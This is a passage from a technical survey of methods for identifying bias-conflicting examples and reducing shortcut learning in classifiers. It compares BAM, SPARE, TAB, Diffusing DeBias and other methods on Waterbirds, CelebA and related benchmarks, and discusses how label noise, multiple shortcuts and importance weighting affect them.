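Deleting exceptions helps a great deal. In the last row, exceptions again make up 1% of the data, and most of the gain disappears even though there are only a fifth as many of them. The biased model therefore needs many aligned images as well as few exceptions.

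Without bias labels, a program has to guess which images to delete. The filter that Lee and colleagues propose, BiasEnsemble, uses the five briefly trained networks described earlier:

1. Train each network with generalised cross-entropy for 1,000 steps, from a different random start.
2. Count a vote for "aligned" from each network that gives the image's label a probability of at least 0.99.
3. Delete the images with fewer than three votes.
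4. Train the biased model on the rest with ordinary cross-entropy, and use its losses to weight all the images, including the deleted ones.

| Dataset (1% exceptions) | Aligned images kept | Exceptions kept | Learning from Failure | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.4% | 76.8% | 81.2% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.6% | 9.5% | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| BFFHQ | 92.2% | 24.4% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
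| BAR (rebuilt) | 98.4% | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.4% |

The filter takes little compute, since its five runs of 1,000 steps total a tenth of the 50,000 steps in the main training. Using five networks also makes the filter more reliable. With one network, accuracy on Dogs & Cats was 77.0% and varied by 6.6 points between runs, compared with 1.1 points with five networks.

However, the filter only moves the stopping time to the five networks, which have to stop training before they learn the exceptions. The same 1,000 steps worked on all four datasets, which is encouraging, but about half of the exceptions in BAR passed the filter, and the biased model can still memorise those.

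BAM, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the exceptions in the data and provides another way to fit them. Each training example i gets its own trainable variable b_i, with one number per class, which is added to the network's scores:

$$J_{\text{BAM}}(\theta,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\left(f(x_i;\theta)+\lambda b_i,\ y_i\right)$$

All the variables start at zero, and λ controls their influence. If g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of example i, a training step with learning rate η changes b_i by −ηλg_i, ignoring the averaging over examples, and this changes the scores by −ηλ²g_i. With λ = 50, λ² is 2,500, so the model can soon fit an example whose loss stays high through that example's own variable.

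For a landbird on land, b_i hardly grows, because thousands of similar pictures soon teach the network to classify it. A waterbird on land keeps a high loss for longer, so its variable grows until it accounts for the label, and after that the picture has little effect on the network. BAM then discards the variables, which hold most of the memorisation of the exceptions, and collects the mistakes the network makes without them. As expected, Li and colleagues found that after 20 epochs on Waterbirds, the variables of aligned images were mostly near zero, while those of exceptions were larger and favoured the correct label.

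The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different lengths of the first training.

| λ | 80 epochs | 100 epochs | 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no variables) | 82.2% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| 20 | 84.7% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Training for 40 extra epochs lowered accuracy by 13 points without the variables, but barely changed it with them at λ = 70. When Li and colleagues tuned the other settings for each λ, the difference was much smaller, with accuracy at 87.1% without the variables and between 88.6% and 90.2% with them. BAM's main benefit is therefore to reduce the harm from a badly chosen stopping time.

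This is strong evidence for a wider window, at least on Waterbirds and up to 120 epochs. But λ has to be large enough to protect against long training, and if it were far too large, the variables could fit every label and leave the network nothing to learn, not even the shortcut.

BAM also differs from Just Train Twice in its second stage, where it continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. Continuing worked better at every stopping time that Li and colleagues tried, so BAM's advantage doesn't come only from a better error set. On CelebA, BAM had higher worst-group accuracy but lower average accuracy, at 88.0% compared with 91.3% for their run of Just Train Twice.

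### Many small classifiers instead of one

A single identification model can be unreliable even when it is trained for the right length of time. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, 2022) found that the share of blond men among such a model's mistakes on CelebA changed a lot with the learning rate, and by up to four points with the random starting parameters alone. They replaced the single model with a committee of models.

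The committee uses features from a network trained on the same images without any labels, which should make the features less dependent on the link between hair colour and gender. This network then stays fixed. Each member is a small two-layer classifier on top of it and trains on its own random subset of the labelled images. On CelebA there are 40 members with 300 images each. If k of the m members classify an image correctly, the main classifier trains on it with weight

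$$w=\frac{1}{k/m+\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.02$$

An image that every member gets wrong has a weight of 50, and one that they all get right has a weight of 0.98. A single correct vote out of 40 lowers the weight from 50 to 22, and 20 correct votes lower it to 1.9.

Kim and colleagues chose small subsets to make the members biased and different from each other, but the small size should also prevent most memorisation. About 93% of CelebA's 162,770 training images are in none of the 40 subsets, so no member trains on their labels, and the votes on these images are much like the held-out predictions used in XRM. A typical subset also contains only two or three blond men, so a member has few chances to learn about them.

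After a warm-up of three to five epochs, the members train alongside the main classifier. Each member also learns to imitate the main classifier's outputs on images outside its own subset. This lowers the weight of exceptions that the main classifier has learned and leaves more weight on the difficult ones. It could also lower the weight of exceptions that the main classifier has only memorised, since the members cannot distinguish the two.

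| Members | Training images for each | Members imitate the main classifier | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | No | 64.1% ± 2.4 |
| 1 | Random subset | No | 72.7% ± 11.7 |
| 40 | All | No | 78.0% ± 4.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | No | 81.3% ± 2.3 |
| 40 | Random subsets | Yes | 85.5% ± 1.4 |

The full method beats Just Train Twice, which reached 81.1% with a larger network. The subsets help with both one member and 40, and adding members makes the results much more stable.

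Accuracy also depends on the features. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with features from a network trained on ImageNet labels and 61.1% with features trained on the CelebA labels. Training a network without labels is the most compute-intensive part of the method and usually takes longer than ordinary training. The method also has many settings. Kim and colleagues searched over six of them on CelebA, though they barely tuned the warm-up. They chose the settings and when to stop based on accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images, and finding those images requires group labels.

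Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, combine a similar committee with generalised cross-entropy. They worry that weighting exceptions too heavily can teach the final model the reverse shortcut, so that it predicts "healthy" for every image from the hospital with the most pneumonia. Their final model learns to agree with the committee where the committee is right and disagree where it is wrong, so it still learns from the images that fit the shortcut.

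### Training only on synthetic images

Diffusing DeBias, which Ciranni and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes furthest in keeping the exceptions away from the identification model. It never trains that model on a real image from the dataset. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Train a diffusion model on the whole training set, with the class labels. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, so it can start from pure noise and produce a new image of a requested class.
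2. Generate 1,000 images of each class.
3. Train the identification model, which Ciranni and colleagues call the bias amplifier, on the synthetic images alone. It uses ordinary cross-entropy for 50 epochs on most datasets.
4. Run it on the real training images. Either use its mistakes to form groups for group DRO, or put its losses into the weight formula of Learning from Failure.

The generated images are mostly bias-aligned because the training images are. A setting called guidance should strengthen this tendency. At each step the diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the class label y and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

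$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,t,y)-w\,\epsilon(x_t,t)$$

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t. A positive w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class from images in general, which for waterbirds includes water.

The generated images may still include some exceptions. About 5% of the waterbirds in the training set are on land, so a diffusion model that copied that proportion would put about 50 of its 1,000 waterbirds on land. The identification model could memorise those 50 pictures, but this wouldn't help it classify the 56 real pictures of waterbirds on land unless the diffusion model had reproduced them. Long training is therefore much less risky than in Just Train Twice.

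On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with the weights from Learning from Failure, about the same as the 90.8% from group DRO with true group labels. BFFHQ was harder, with only 0.5% exceptions. Accuracy on its bias-conflicting test faces was 74.7% with group DRO and 70.9% with the weights, compared with 60.1% for ordinary training, 62.2% for Just Train Twice and 63.0% for Learning from Failure.

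Ciranni and colleagues also report that the synthetic-image model distinguishes aligned from conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, which they call very high. If these figures count all training images, labeling every image as aligned would be more accurate, at 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ. The reconstructed error set of Just Train Twice would score about 94.5% on Waterbirds, even though it misses half of the exceptions.

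An accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds means about 527 errors, but there are only 240 exceptions to find, so more than half of the misclassified images must be aligned. The good final results suggest that the error set includes most of the real exceptions, but recall and precision for each group would be more informative.

A stricter rule for identifying exceptions helps when they are very rare. The version with group DRO counts an image as an exception only if the model misclassifies it and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average. Counting every misclassified image instead lowered accuracy on the conflicting BFFHQ faces from 74.7% to 71.4%, but changed accuracy on Waterbirds by only half a point.

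The drawback is having to train a diffusion model. Training on the 19,200 BFFHQ images took about 14 hours on one data-centre GPU, even after Ciranni and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels. They warn that the generated images may be worse if the dataset is very small. The number of synthetic images also matters. With 100 instead of the usual number, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3%.

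### Using outputs and losses from earlier in training

A network's outputs contain more information than whether its prediction is right. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* uses this in SPARE, whose theory says that the groups separate within each class early in training. The algorithm is short:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output. An automatic measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number.
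3. Train the final model on batches drawn at random, with smaller clusters sampled more often.

SPARE samples each example in cluster V with probability proportional to |V|^(−λ), so the cluster's total probability is proportional to |V|^(1−λ). With λ = 0, sampling follows the original data. With λ = 1 and perfect clusters on Waterbirds, each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the sample for the second training run. SPARE sets λ from the same measure of separation, so users don't have to tune it.

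Worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. The same clusters reached only 86.2% on Waterbirds with Just Train Twice's repetition scheme, so about 5 of the 8.5 points gained there came from the sampling. The sampling also takes less computation, because it doesn't enlarge the training set.

SPARE makes the search for a stopping time much shorter, but someone still has to choose the epoch. For the reported results, the researchers searched only the first one or two epochs and used the one at which the clusters best matched the validation set's group labels. The ImageNet subset had no such labels, so they looked at the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs and chose epoch 8. With these clusters, SPARE identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice, whose settings the researchers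 had tuned with group labels.

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this choice by recording the loss of every training example after every epoch until the model has converged. Its method, TAB, then splits each class into two clusters of similar loss histories and treats the smaller one as the likely exceptions. It repeats random examples from this cluster until both are the same size, then trains a new model on the resulting dataset.

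A memorised exception has a low loss at the end, but its earlier losses are still on record. Suppose its loss is 2 higher than that of a typical aligned image for 25 epochs and about the same afterwards. The distance between the two histories is

$$\sqrt{25\times 2^2}=10$$

and it is still 10 if training continues for another hundred epochs. Training for too long therefore does little damage to the clusters.

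TAB found only about 41% of the exceptions on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also say that exceptions make up 66% of the new Waterbirds training set, but if the set is built as they describe, the share can't be much above 50%, because the smaller clusters supply only half of the set and the larger ones contain very few exceptions. The 66% may be the share in the smaller clusters alone.

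The next table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when no method uses group labels to choose its settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected the other methods' settings by average validation accuracy. The last column is calculated from their figures for how much better each method's best setting would have been.

| Method | Chosen by average accuracy | Best setting tried (calculated) |
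|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 46% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 60% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 68% |
| TAB | 55.9% | 55.9% (nothing to choose) |

TAB does best when there is no way to tell which settings are good. With group labels for validation, both older methods would have beaten it. On CelebA its gain over ERM was smaller, from 34.8% to 40.0%, matching Learning from Failure. All these figures are low partly because the networks were smaller than in most comparisons and were trained on only 15% of CelebA.

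A single TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ERM on the TAB paper's version of Colored MNIST, but Just Train Twice was almost 15 times slower than TAB overall once the search for its settings was included. TAB also has to store every example's loss at every epoch, which could become a problem on very large datasets.

### Blurring the inputs of a fully trained model

Kumar looks for exceptions only after the identification model has fitted the training set. A small change to an image should be more likely to alter the model's prediction if the model memorised that image than if it applied a rule shared by thousands of images. The method therefore blurs each training image, with a blur about a tenth as wide as the image, and flags the image if its predicted label changes. This takes two predictions per image and no further training of the identification model.

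| Group | Training images | Share flagged | Images flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% | 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% | 39 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 37 |

The flags catch 70% of the exceptions with 37% precision, while Just Train Twice catches about 49% with about 46% precision. The flags work equally well on both rare groups.

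Kumar then divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and samples all four sets equally in a second training run. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were sampled equally.

Wrongly flagged images weaken the rebalancing, although Kumar argues that they do little harm. About two thirds of the flagged landbirds are on land, so equal sampling still gives most landbirds their usual background. By the published percentages, a classifier that used only the background would be right on about 78% of the second training set, compared with about 49% if the method had flagged the same 169 exceptions and nothing else. The wrongly flagged images may explain part of the remaining gap to true group labels.

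The flags may also have an explanation other than memorisation. Blurring removes the details of a beak or feathers but leaves a forest looking green. A network that had learned to recognise waterbirds could therefore lose that evidence, rely on the background instead, and change its prediction for a waterbird on land. The test would still be useful, since it would find exceptions however the network had fitted them, but only if the shortcut survives blurring. A pneumonia detector that relied on a small hospital marker, which blurring could erase, might change its predictions on the aligned X-rays instead.

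The evidence so far comes from one dataset, with one training run per method, and Kumar hasn't tested other amounts of blur. The gain of 23.5 points is too large to be noise in the test set, which has 642 waterbirds on land, but it doesn't show that the method works on faces or text.

### Which repairs remove the stopping time?

| Method | What happens to the stopping time | What the user chooses instead |
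|---|---|---|
| BiasEnsemble filter | Moves to five short training runs | Length of those runs, probability threshold |
| BAM | Matters much less if λ is large | λ |
| Biased committee | Short warm-up, little tuned, but the main training still stops early | Number of members, subset size and other settings |
| Diffusing DeBias | Mostly removed, since the model never trains on the real exceptions | Diffusion training, guidance, number of images |
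| SPARE | Limited to the first few epochs | Which of those epochs to use |
| TAB | Removed, because the whole history counts | Nothing |
| Blur test | Removed, but the model must train to convergence | Type and amount of blur |

BAM, SPARE and the filter make a good stopping time easier to find or reduce the harm from missing it. Diffusing DeBias, TAB and the blur test come closest to removing the need for one, but of these three, only TAB adds no new setting.

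Better identification also can't solve the problem of choosing the final model's settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave group DRO the true group of every training image, but it reached only 68.5% on Waterbirds when they chose its settings by average accuracy.

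## When do the mistakes point to the wrong examples?

Even with ideal timing, an identification model can identify only the examples that contradict the pattern it learned first. Upweighting those examples helps if their labels are correct and the pattern is a shortcut. It may not be enough if the data also contain a second shortcut.

### Wrong labels

A network that uses only the background predicts "landbird" for both a real waterbird on land and a forest landbird mislabelled "waterbird", so both end up in the error set.

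Suppose 5% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. That is about 240 labels, as many as there are bias-conflicting images. The expected counts show where the wrong labels end up.

| Recorded label and background | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterbird" on land | 53 | 175 | 77% |
| "Landbird" on water | 175 | 53 | 23% |
| "Waterbird" on water | 1,004 | 9 | 1% |
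| "Landbird" on land | 3,323 | 3 | 0.1% |

An identification model that used only the background would select the examples in the first two rows, so half of its 456 mistakes would be on mislabelled examples. The smallest group is affected most, because the mislabelled examples that look like it come from the largest group.

Upweighting then makes the problem much worse. With λ_up = 100, the type of bird would match the recorded label on only 54% of the second training set. The background in reverse (land means waterbird, water means landbird) would match it on 91%. For a noise rate η, the bird remains the better predictor only if

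$$\lambda_{\text{up}}<\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

An upweighting factor of 100 therefore tolerates a noise rate of just under 1%, a factor of 50 about 2%, and the factor of 6 used on the text datasets about 14%. This bound is only a rough guide because it assumes two classes, random label flips and an identification model that uses only the shortcut.

Lee and colleagues (2022) tested random label flips on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*. The table gives worst-group accuracies, including those of their own method, END.

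| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
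| CelebA | JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

At 20% noise, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%, far worse than guessing. A classifier that always predicted the opposite of what the background suggests would get about 5%, so the calculation above probably explains much of the failure. JTT did better at 10% noise than the bound suggests, perhaps because validation led to gentler settings. Learning from Failure's performance hardly changed on Waterbirds, but it had gained little over ERM there even without noise. On CelebA, where it had gained 30 points, 10% noise ruined its performance.

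END selects examples by the identification model's uncertainty instead of its mistakes. Uncertainty depends on the image, not the recorded label. The model can confidently classify a mislabelled landbird on land as a landbird, and END then does not select the image. For a waterbird on land, the bird and the background suggest different labels, so the model's prediction should be less confident. To keep the model from memorising wrong labels or becoming overconfident, END trains it with a noise-resistant loss, penalises confident predictions and averages several saved versions of the network.

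This requires an identification model that has partly learned to recognise birds. A model that used only the background would assign the same confidence to a waterbird on land as to a landbird on land. END therefore needs a less biased identification model than Learning from Failure does.

### Removing suspected outliers

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, keep JTT's error set but remove suspicious examples before upweighting it. Their method measures how far each example lies from the average of its class in the network's last hidden layer, using the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of the class in each direction:

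$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}$$

Here x is the example's hidden-layer output, and μ_y and Σ_y are the mean and covariance of its class. If the distance is improbably large under a chi-squared distribution, the misclassified example stays in the training set but gets no extra weight. (The selection rule printed in the paper appears to have its two cases the wrong way round.)

They tested this on MultiNLI and on FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In FEVER, 86% of the training claims with a negation word are refuted, so negation is a shortcut for predicting "refuted". Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

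| Method | FEVER | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.6% (87.8%) | 72.0% (84.9%) |
| JTT | 50.5% (86.8%) | 75.5% (83.0%) |
| JTT without outliers | 50.2% (87.4%) | 77.3% (83.0%) |

The filter removed 2,077 examples from the FEVER error set and 1,821 from the MultiNLI error set. Chen and colleagues read random samples of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged examples from each dataset. In FEVER, they found 24 labelling errors among the flagged examples and 1 among the unflagged ones. In MultiNLI, they found 10 and 4. The filter does find labelling errors, but most of the examples it flags are correctly labelled.

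Removing outliers is a concern because genuine exceptions can also be outliers. In FEVER, most of the examples the filter removed were supported claims, and supported claims with a negation word are the worst group. Accuracy on that group didn't improve, possibly because the filter discarded useful exceptions along with the errors.

### Comparing images with a trusted reference set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* doesn't use an identification model. Its method, POTER, weights the training images by comparing them with a reference set of validation images whose labels and groups are known:

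1. Pass all the images through a pretrained network to get their features.
2. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images. Moving weight between two images costs the squared distance between their features.
3. For each training image, calculate f, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more weight.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are, then rescale so that every class has the same total.
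5. Train one model with these weights.

In most of the tests, the Waterbirds reference set is the 599 validation images from the two rare groups. POTER compares a landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" with real waterbirds on land. The mislabelled image's features are far from those of the real waterbirds, so it gets little weight. With 30% random label noise, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA. Group DRO, which used true group labels for training, fell to 52.2% and 54.8%. On CivilComments, POTER's advantage disappeared at 30% noise, where it scored 63.1% and two simpler methods scored 62.9% and 63.3%.

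A second test compared POTER with KNN-RAD when all the noise was in the rare groups. KNN-RAD uses similar examples to correct each label before retraining the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Labels flipped within the rare groups | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 30% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
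| 60% | 7.5% | 78.3% | 63.7% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, 60% noise affects only 144 of the 4,795 labels, or 3%, and leaves about 22 waterbirds on land with the right label. Once most of an image's neighbours have wrong labels, changing its label to match theirs does harm.

This noise would affect JTT differently from random noise. If a waterbird on land is mislabelled "landbird", its label matches its background, so it would probably stay out of the error set. JTT would lose many exceptions but wouldn't repeat the wrong labels a hundred times. It might handle this noise better than 5% random noise, but the comparison doesn't include JTT.

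POTER's robustness depends on the reference set. It still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images, but flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered its score to 82.5%. POTER therefore mostly moves the need for clean labels to a smaller dataset.

Before the second training, a JTT user can relabel a few hundred random training examples by hand to estimate η, then compare λ_up with the bound. Checking a sample of the error set also helps, because wrong labels will be more concentrated there. The Waterbirds error set has only about 258 images, so someone could check all of them.

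### When the easy feature is the right one

JTT, Learning from Failure and XRM all treat the feature a network learns first as the shortcut, which backfires if that feature should determine the label.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, each with two classes and two colours. The training data combine two collections. The right feature agrees with the label equally often in both, while the other feature agrees at different rates in each and only 10% of the time in the test data. Colour is easier to learn than shape in every version.

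| Version | Right feature | Shape agrees with label (pooled) | Colour agrees with label (pooled) | ERM | XRM with group DRO | Using only the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Shape | 75% and 75% (75%) | 80% and 90% (85%) | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 80% and 70% (75%) | 85% and 85% (85%) | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| InverseCMNIST | Shape | 85% and 85% (85%) | 70% and 80% (75%) | 67% | 82% | 85% |
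| InverseMCOLOR | Colour | 80% and 90% (85%) | 75% and 75% (75%) | 75% | 40% | 75% |

Once the collections are pooled, CMNIST and MCOLOR are the same dataset. In each, shape and colour both agree with the label on 63.75% of images, only colour agrees on 21.25%, only shape on 11.25%, and neither on 3.75%. InverseCMNIST and InverseMCOLOR form another identical pair. A user with only the pooled data can't tell which member of a pair they have, so they can't know whether to use XRM or ERM.

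Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this problem is general. Features are invariant if their relationship to the label is stable, and spurious if it isn't. For any pooled distribution of features and labels in which spurious features occur with the label, another process can generate exactly the same distribution but have a different set of invariant features, including some of the old spurious ones, so more data of the same kind can't show which process is the real one.

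The tests by Lin and colleagues on CMNIST and MCOLOR show the consequence in numbers. Suppose a classifier follows shape on a fraction s of the images where shape and colour disagree, and colour on the rest. Its test accuracies should be

$$\text{CMNIST}=0.10+0.65\,s,\qquad \text{MCOLOR}=0.85-0.75\,s$$

so any gain on one dataset is a loss on the other. The last column below uses each method's CMNIST accuracy to predict its MCOLOR accuracy. EIIL is an earlier method that infers groups from a biased model. IRM looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every collection, and here it was told which collection each image came from.

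| Method | CMNIST | MCOLOR | MCOLOR predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 79.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 72.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 19.0% |
| IRM | 66.4% | 84.7% | 19.9% |

The three methods that saw only pooled data fit the prediction to within about two points. IRM does well on both datasets because it had more information. The XRM results don't fit, because a classifier that gets 82% on InverseCMNIST should get about 13% on InverseMCOLOR, not 40%. Something besides the pooled data must have differed between those runs, perhaps the settings. The real conflict may therefore be stronger than the XRM results suggest.

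These methods can still work despite the theorem, but they depend on the assumption that the bias is malignant, in the terms of Nam and colleagues. This assumption is often reasonable for photographs, since few people would want a bird classifier to use the background. It is harder to justify for medical or scientific data in which nobody knows the right feature.

Information about where or when each example was collected can help. ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses such information to divide the data into environments. It needs two conditions to hold:

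- Once the invariant features are known, the extra information says nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data changes its relationship to the label.

On satellite images of land cover, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy in a new region with location and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 61.7% for Learning from Failure. Lin and colleagues think accuracy was lower with climate because climate helps predict land cover directly, which violates the first condition.

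A user can make a simpler check with the same kind of information by training the identification model briefly and measuring its accuracy separately for each hospital, camera or year. A model that used only colour would get 80% and 90% on the two CMNIST collections, but 85% on both MCOLOR collections. A large difference suggests that the easy feature is unreliable, though some sites may also have harder examples than others. Similar accuracies are weaker evidence that it is reliable, because a shortcut can hold at every training site and fail at a new one.

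### Several shortcuts at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to test what happens when the data contain two shortcuts. Most urban cars, such as sedans, appear on urban backgrounds beside objects such as fire hydrants, and most country cars, such as trucks, appear on country backgrounds beside objects such as cows. The background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. *GRIT* (2025) reports that each label has 3,610 training images where both match, 190 where only the background doesn't match, 190 where only the object doesn't match, and 10 where neither matches.

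These counts show how upweighting can fail. Suppose the identification model uses only the background. It misclassifies 200 images per label, and the object still agrees with the label in 190 of them, or 95%. The table shows the effect of upweighting these images by a factor of 19.

| Training data | Background predicts the label | Object predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
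| Reweighted, identification model used only the background | 50% | 95% |
| Reweighted, identification model used both cues equally | 72.5% | 72.5% |

In the second row, the background is now useless as a shortcut but the object is exactly as good a shortcut as before, so the final model will probably rely on the object more. The last row assumes that the identification model gets half of the images right when the two cues disagree. Its mistakes then include exceptions to both shortcuts, so upweighting them weakens both.

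Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that methods designed to combat shortcuts often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other. Worst-group accuracy can hide this because it mostly reflects the images where both shortcuts are misleading. The researchers therefore report the drop in accuracy separately for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, and both.

Later papers still compare methods by worst-group accuracy. The figures below come from *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024).

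| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 34.0% |
| JTT | 95.9% | 55.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% |
| SPARE | 96.6% | 76.9% |

With two shortcuts, JTT still almost doubles ERM's worst-group accuracy, but it is about 20 points behind group DRO with true group labels. SPARE probably does better than JTT because it can divide a class into more than two clusters, while an error set only splits it in two. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0% for a method that first looks for recurring visual concepts.

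Several papers report the same figures for the older methods, but these aren't independent replications. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* calculated worst-group accuracy from the accuracy drops in the original study. The test set also has only 500 images, according to the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, so both cues are misleading in only about 125 of them, and differences of a few points mean little.

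*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with shortcuts one at a time. In its example, most cows appear on grass in daylight and most camels in the desert at night. A network first learns the background. If the examples it has learned are then dropped, it learns the lighting next, and then the animals. Sebra drops examples as the network learns them, ranks them by when they were learned, and uses the ranking to train the final model. It reports an average improvement of 10% on UrbanCars over earlier methods without group labels. However, it assumes that examples are hard to learn because they contain few shortcuts. Mislabelled examples are also hard to learn, so they could be ranked among the most useful.

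If candidate cues are recorded, a user can measure how well each one predicts the label before and after upweighting. A cue that still predicts the label 95% of the time after upweighting, like the object in the example above, is still available as a shortcut. If a suspected cue is not recorded, the user can add it to held-out images and measure the change in accuracy. Li, Evtimov and colleagues did this after noticing that many ImageNet pictures of cartons had a watermark. Putting a similar watermark on every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Running such a test on both the ERM model and the final model would show whether upweighting had increased or reduced reliance on the cue.

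## Does the extra weight change what the final model learns?

Finding the right examples isn't enough if the final model can memorise them. Suppose the error set contains all 56 waterbirds on land, correctly labelled, and the final model trains on each of them 100 times per epoch. The copies are identical, so they don't make an image harder to memorise. Once the model has memorised the images, the upweight factor multiplies a loss close to zero.

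Under cross-entropy, an image whose correct label has probability p has a gradient of size 1 − p. A memorised image with p = 0.9999 and a weight of 100 therefore has a weighted gradient of size 0.01, the same as an unweighted image with p = 0.99.

### Weights that fade during training

Repeating examples is a form of importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight so that the training data can represent data with different proportions. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested its effect on networks that can fit all their training data. They trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. The ratio between the two class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and training lasted 1,000 epochs.

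Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same weights but different random starts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some random variation. Still, the weights seem to have had little effect on the final model.

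The effect of the weights fades slowly. BERT, a language network, usually trains for three or four epochs on a new task, but Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 before the most heavily weighted models stabilized. Just Train Twice trains its final text models for at most five epochs, so the weights should still affect those models.

A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect of the extra weight, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The effect also survived 1,000 epochs in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but disappeared when the network was trained without it. The ResNet-50 models in Just Train Twice use batch normalisation, so they may retain some of the effect even without a strong penalty.

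### The maximum-margin argument

Logistic regression shows why weights can stop mattering. Suppose a linear model with parameters w can separate the two classes, and write z_i = y_i w·x_i for its score on example i, with labels of +1 and −1. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where training leads:

1. Once every score is positive, making w longer always lowers the loss, so w grows forever.
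2. For large scores, each example's pull on w is proportional to e^(−z_i). As w grows, the examples with the lowest scores provide almost all of the pull.
3. The direction of w therefore approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training examples:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

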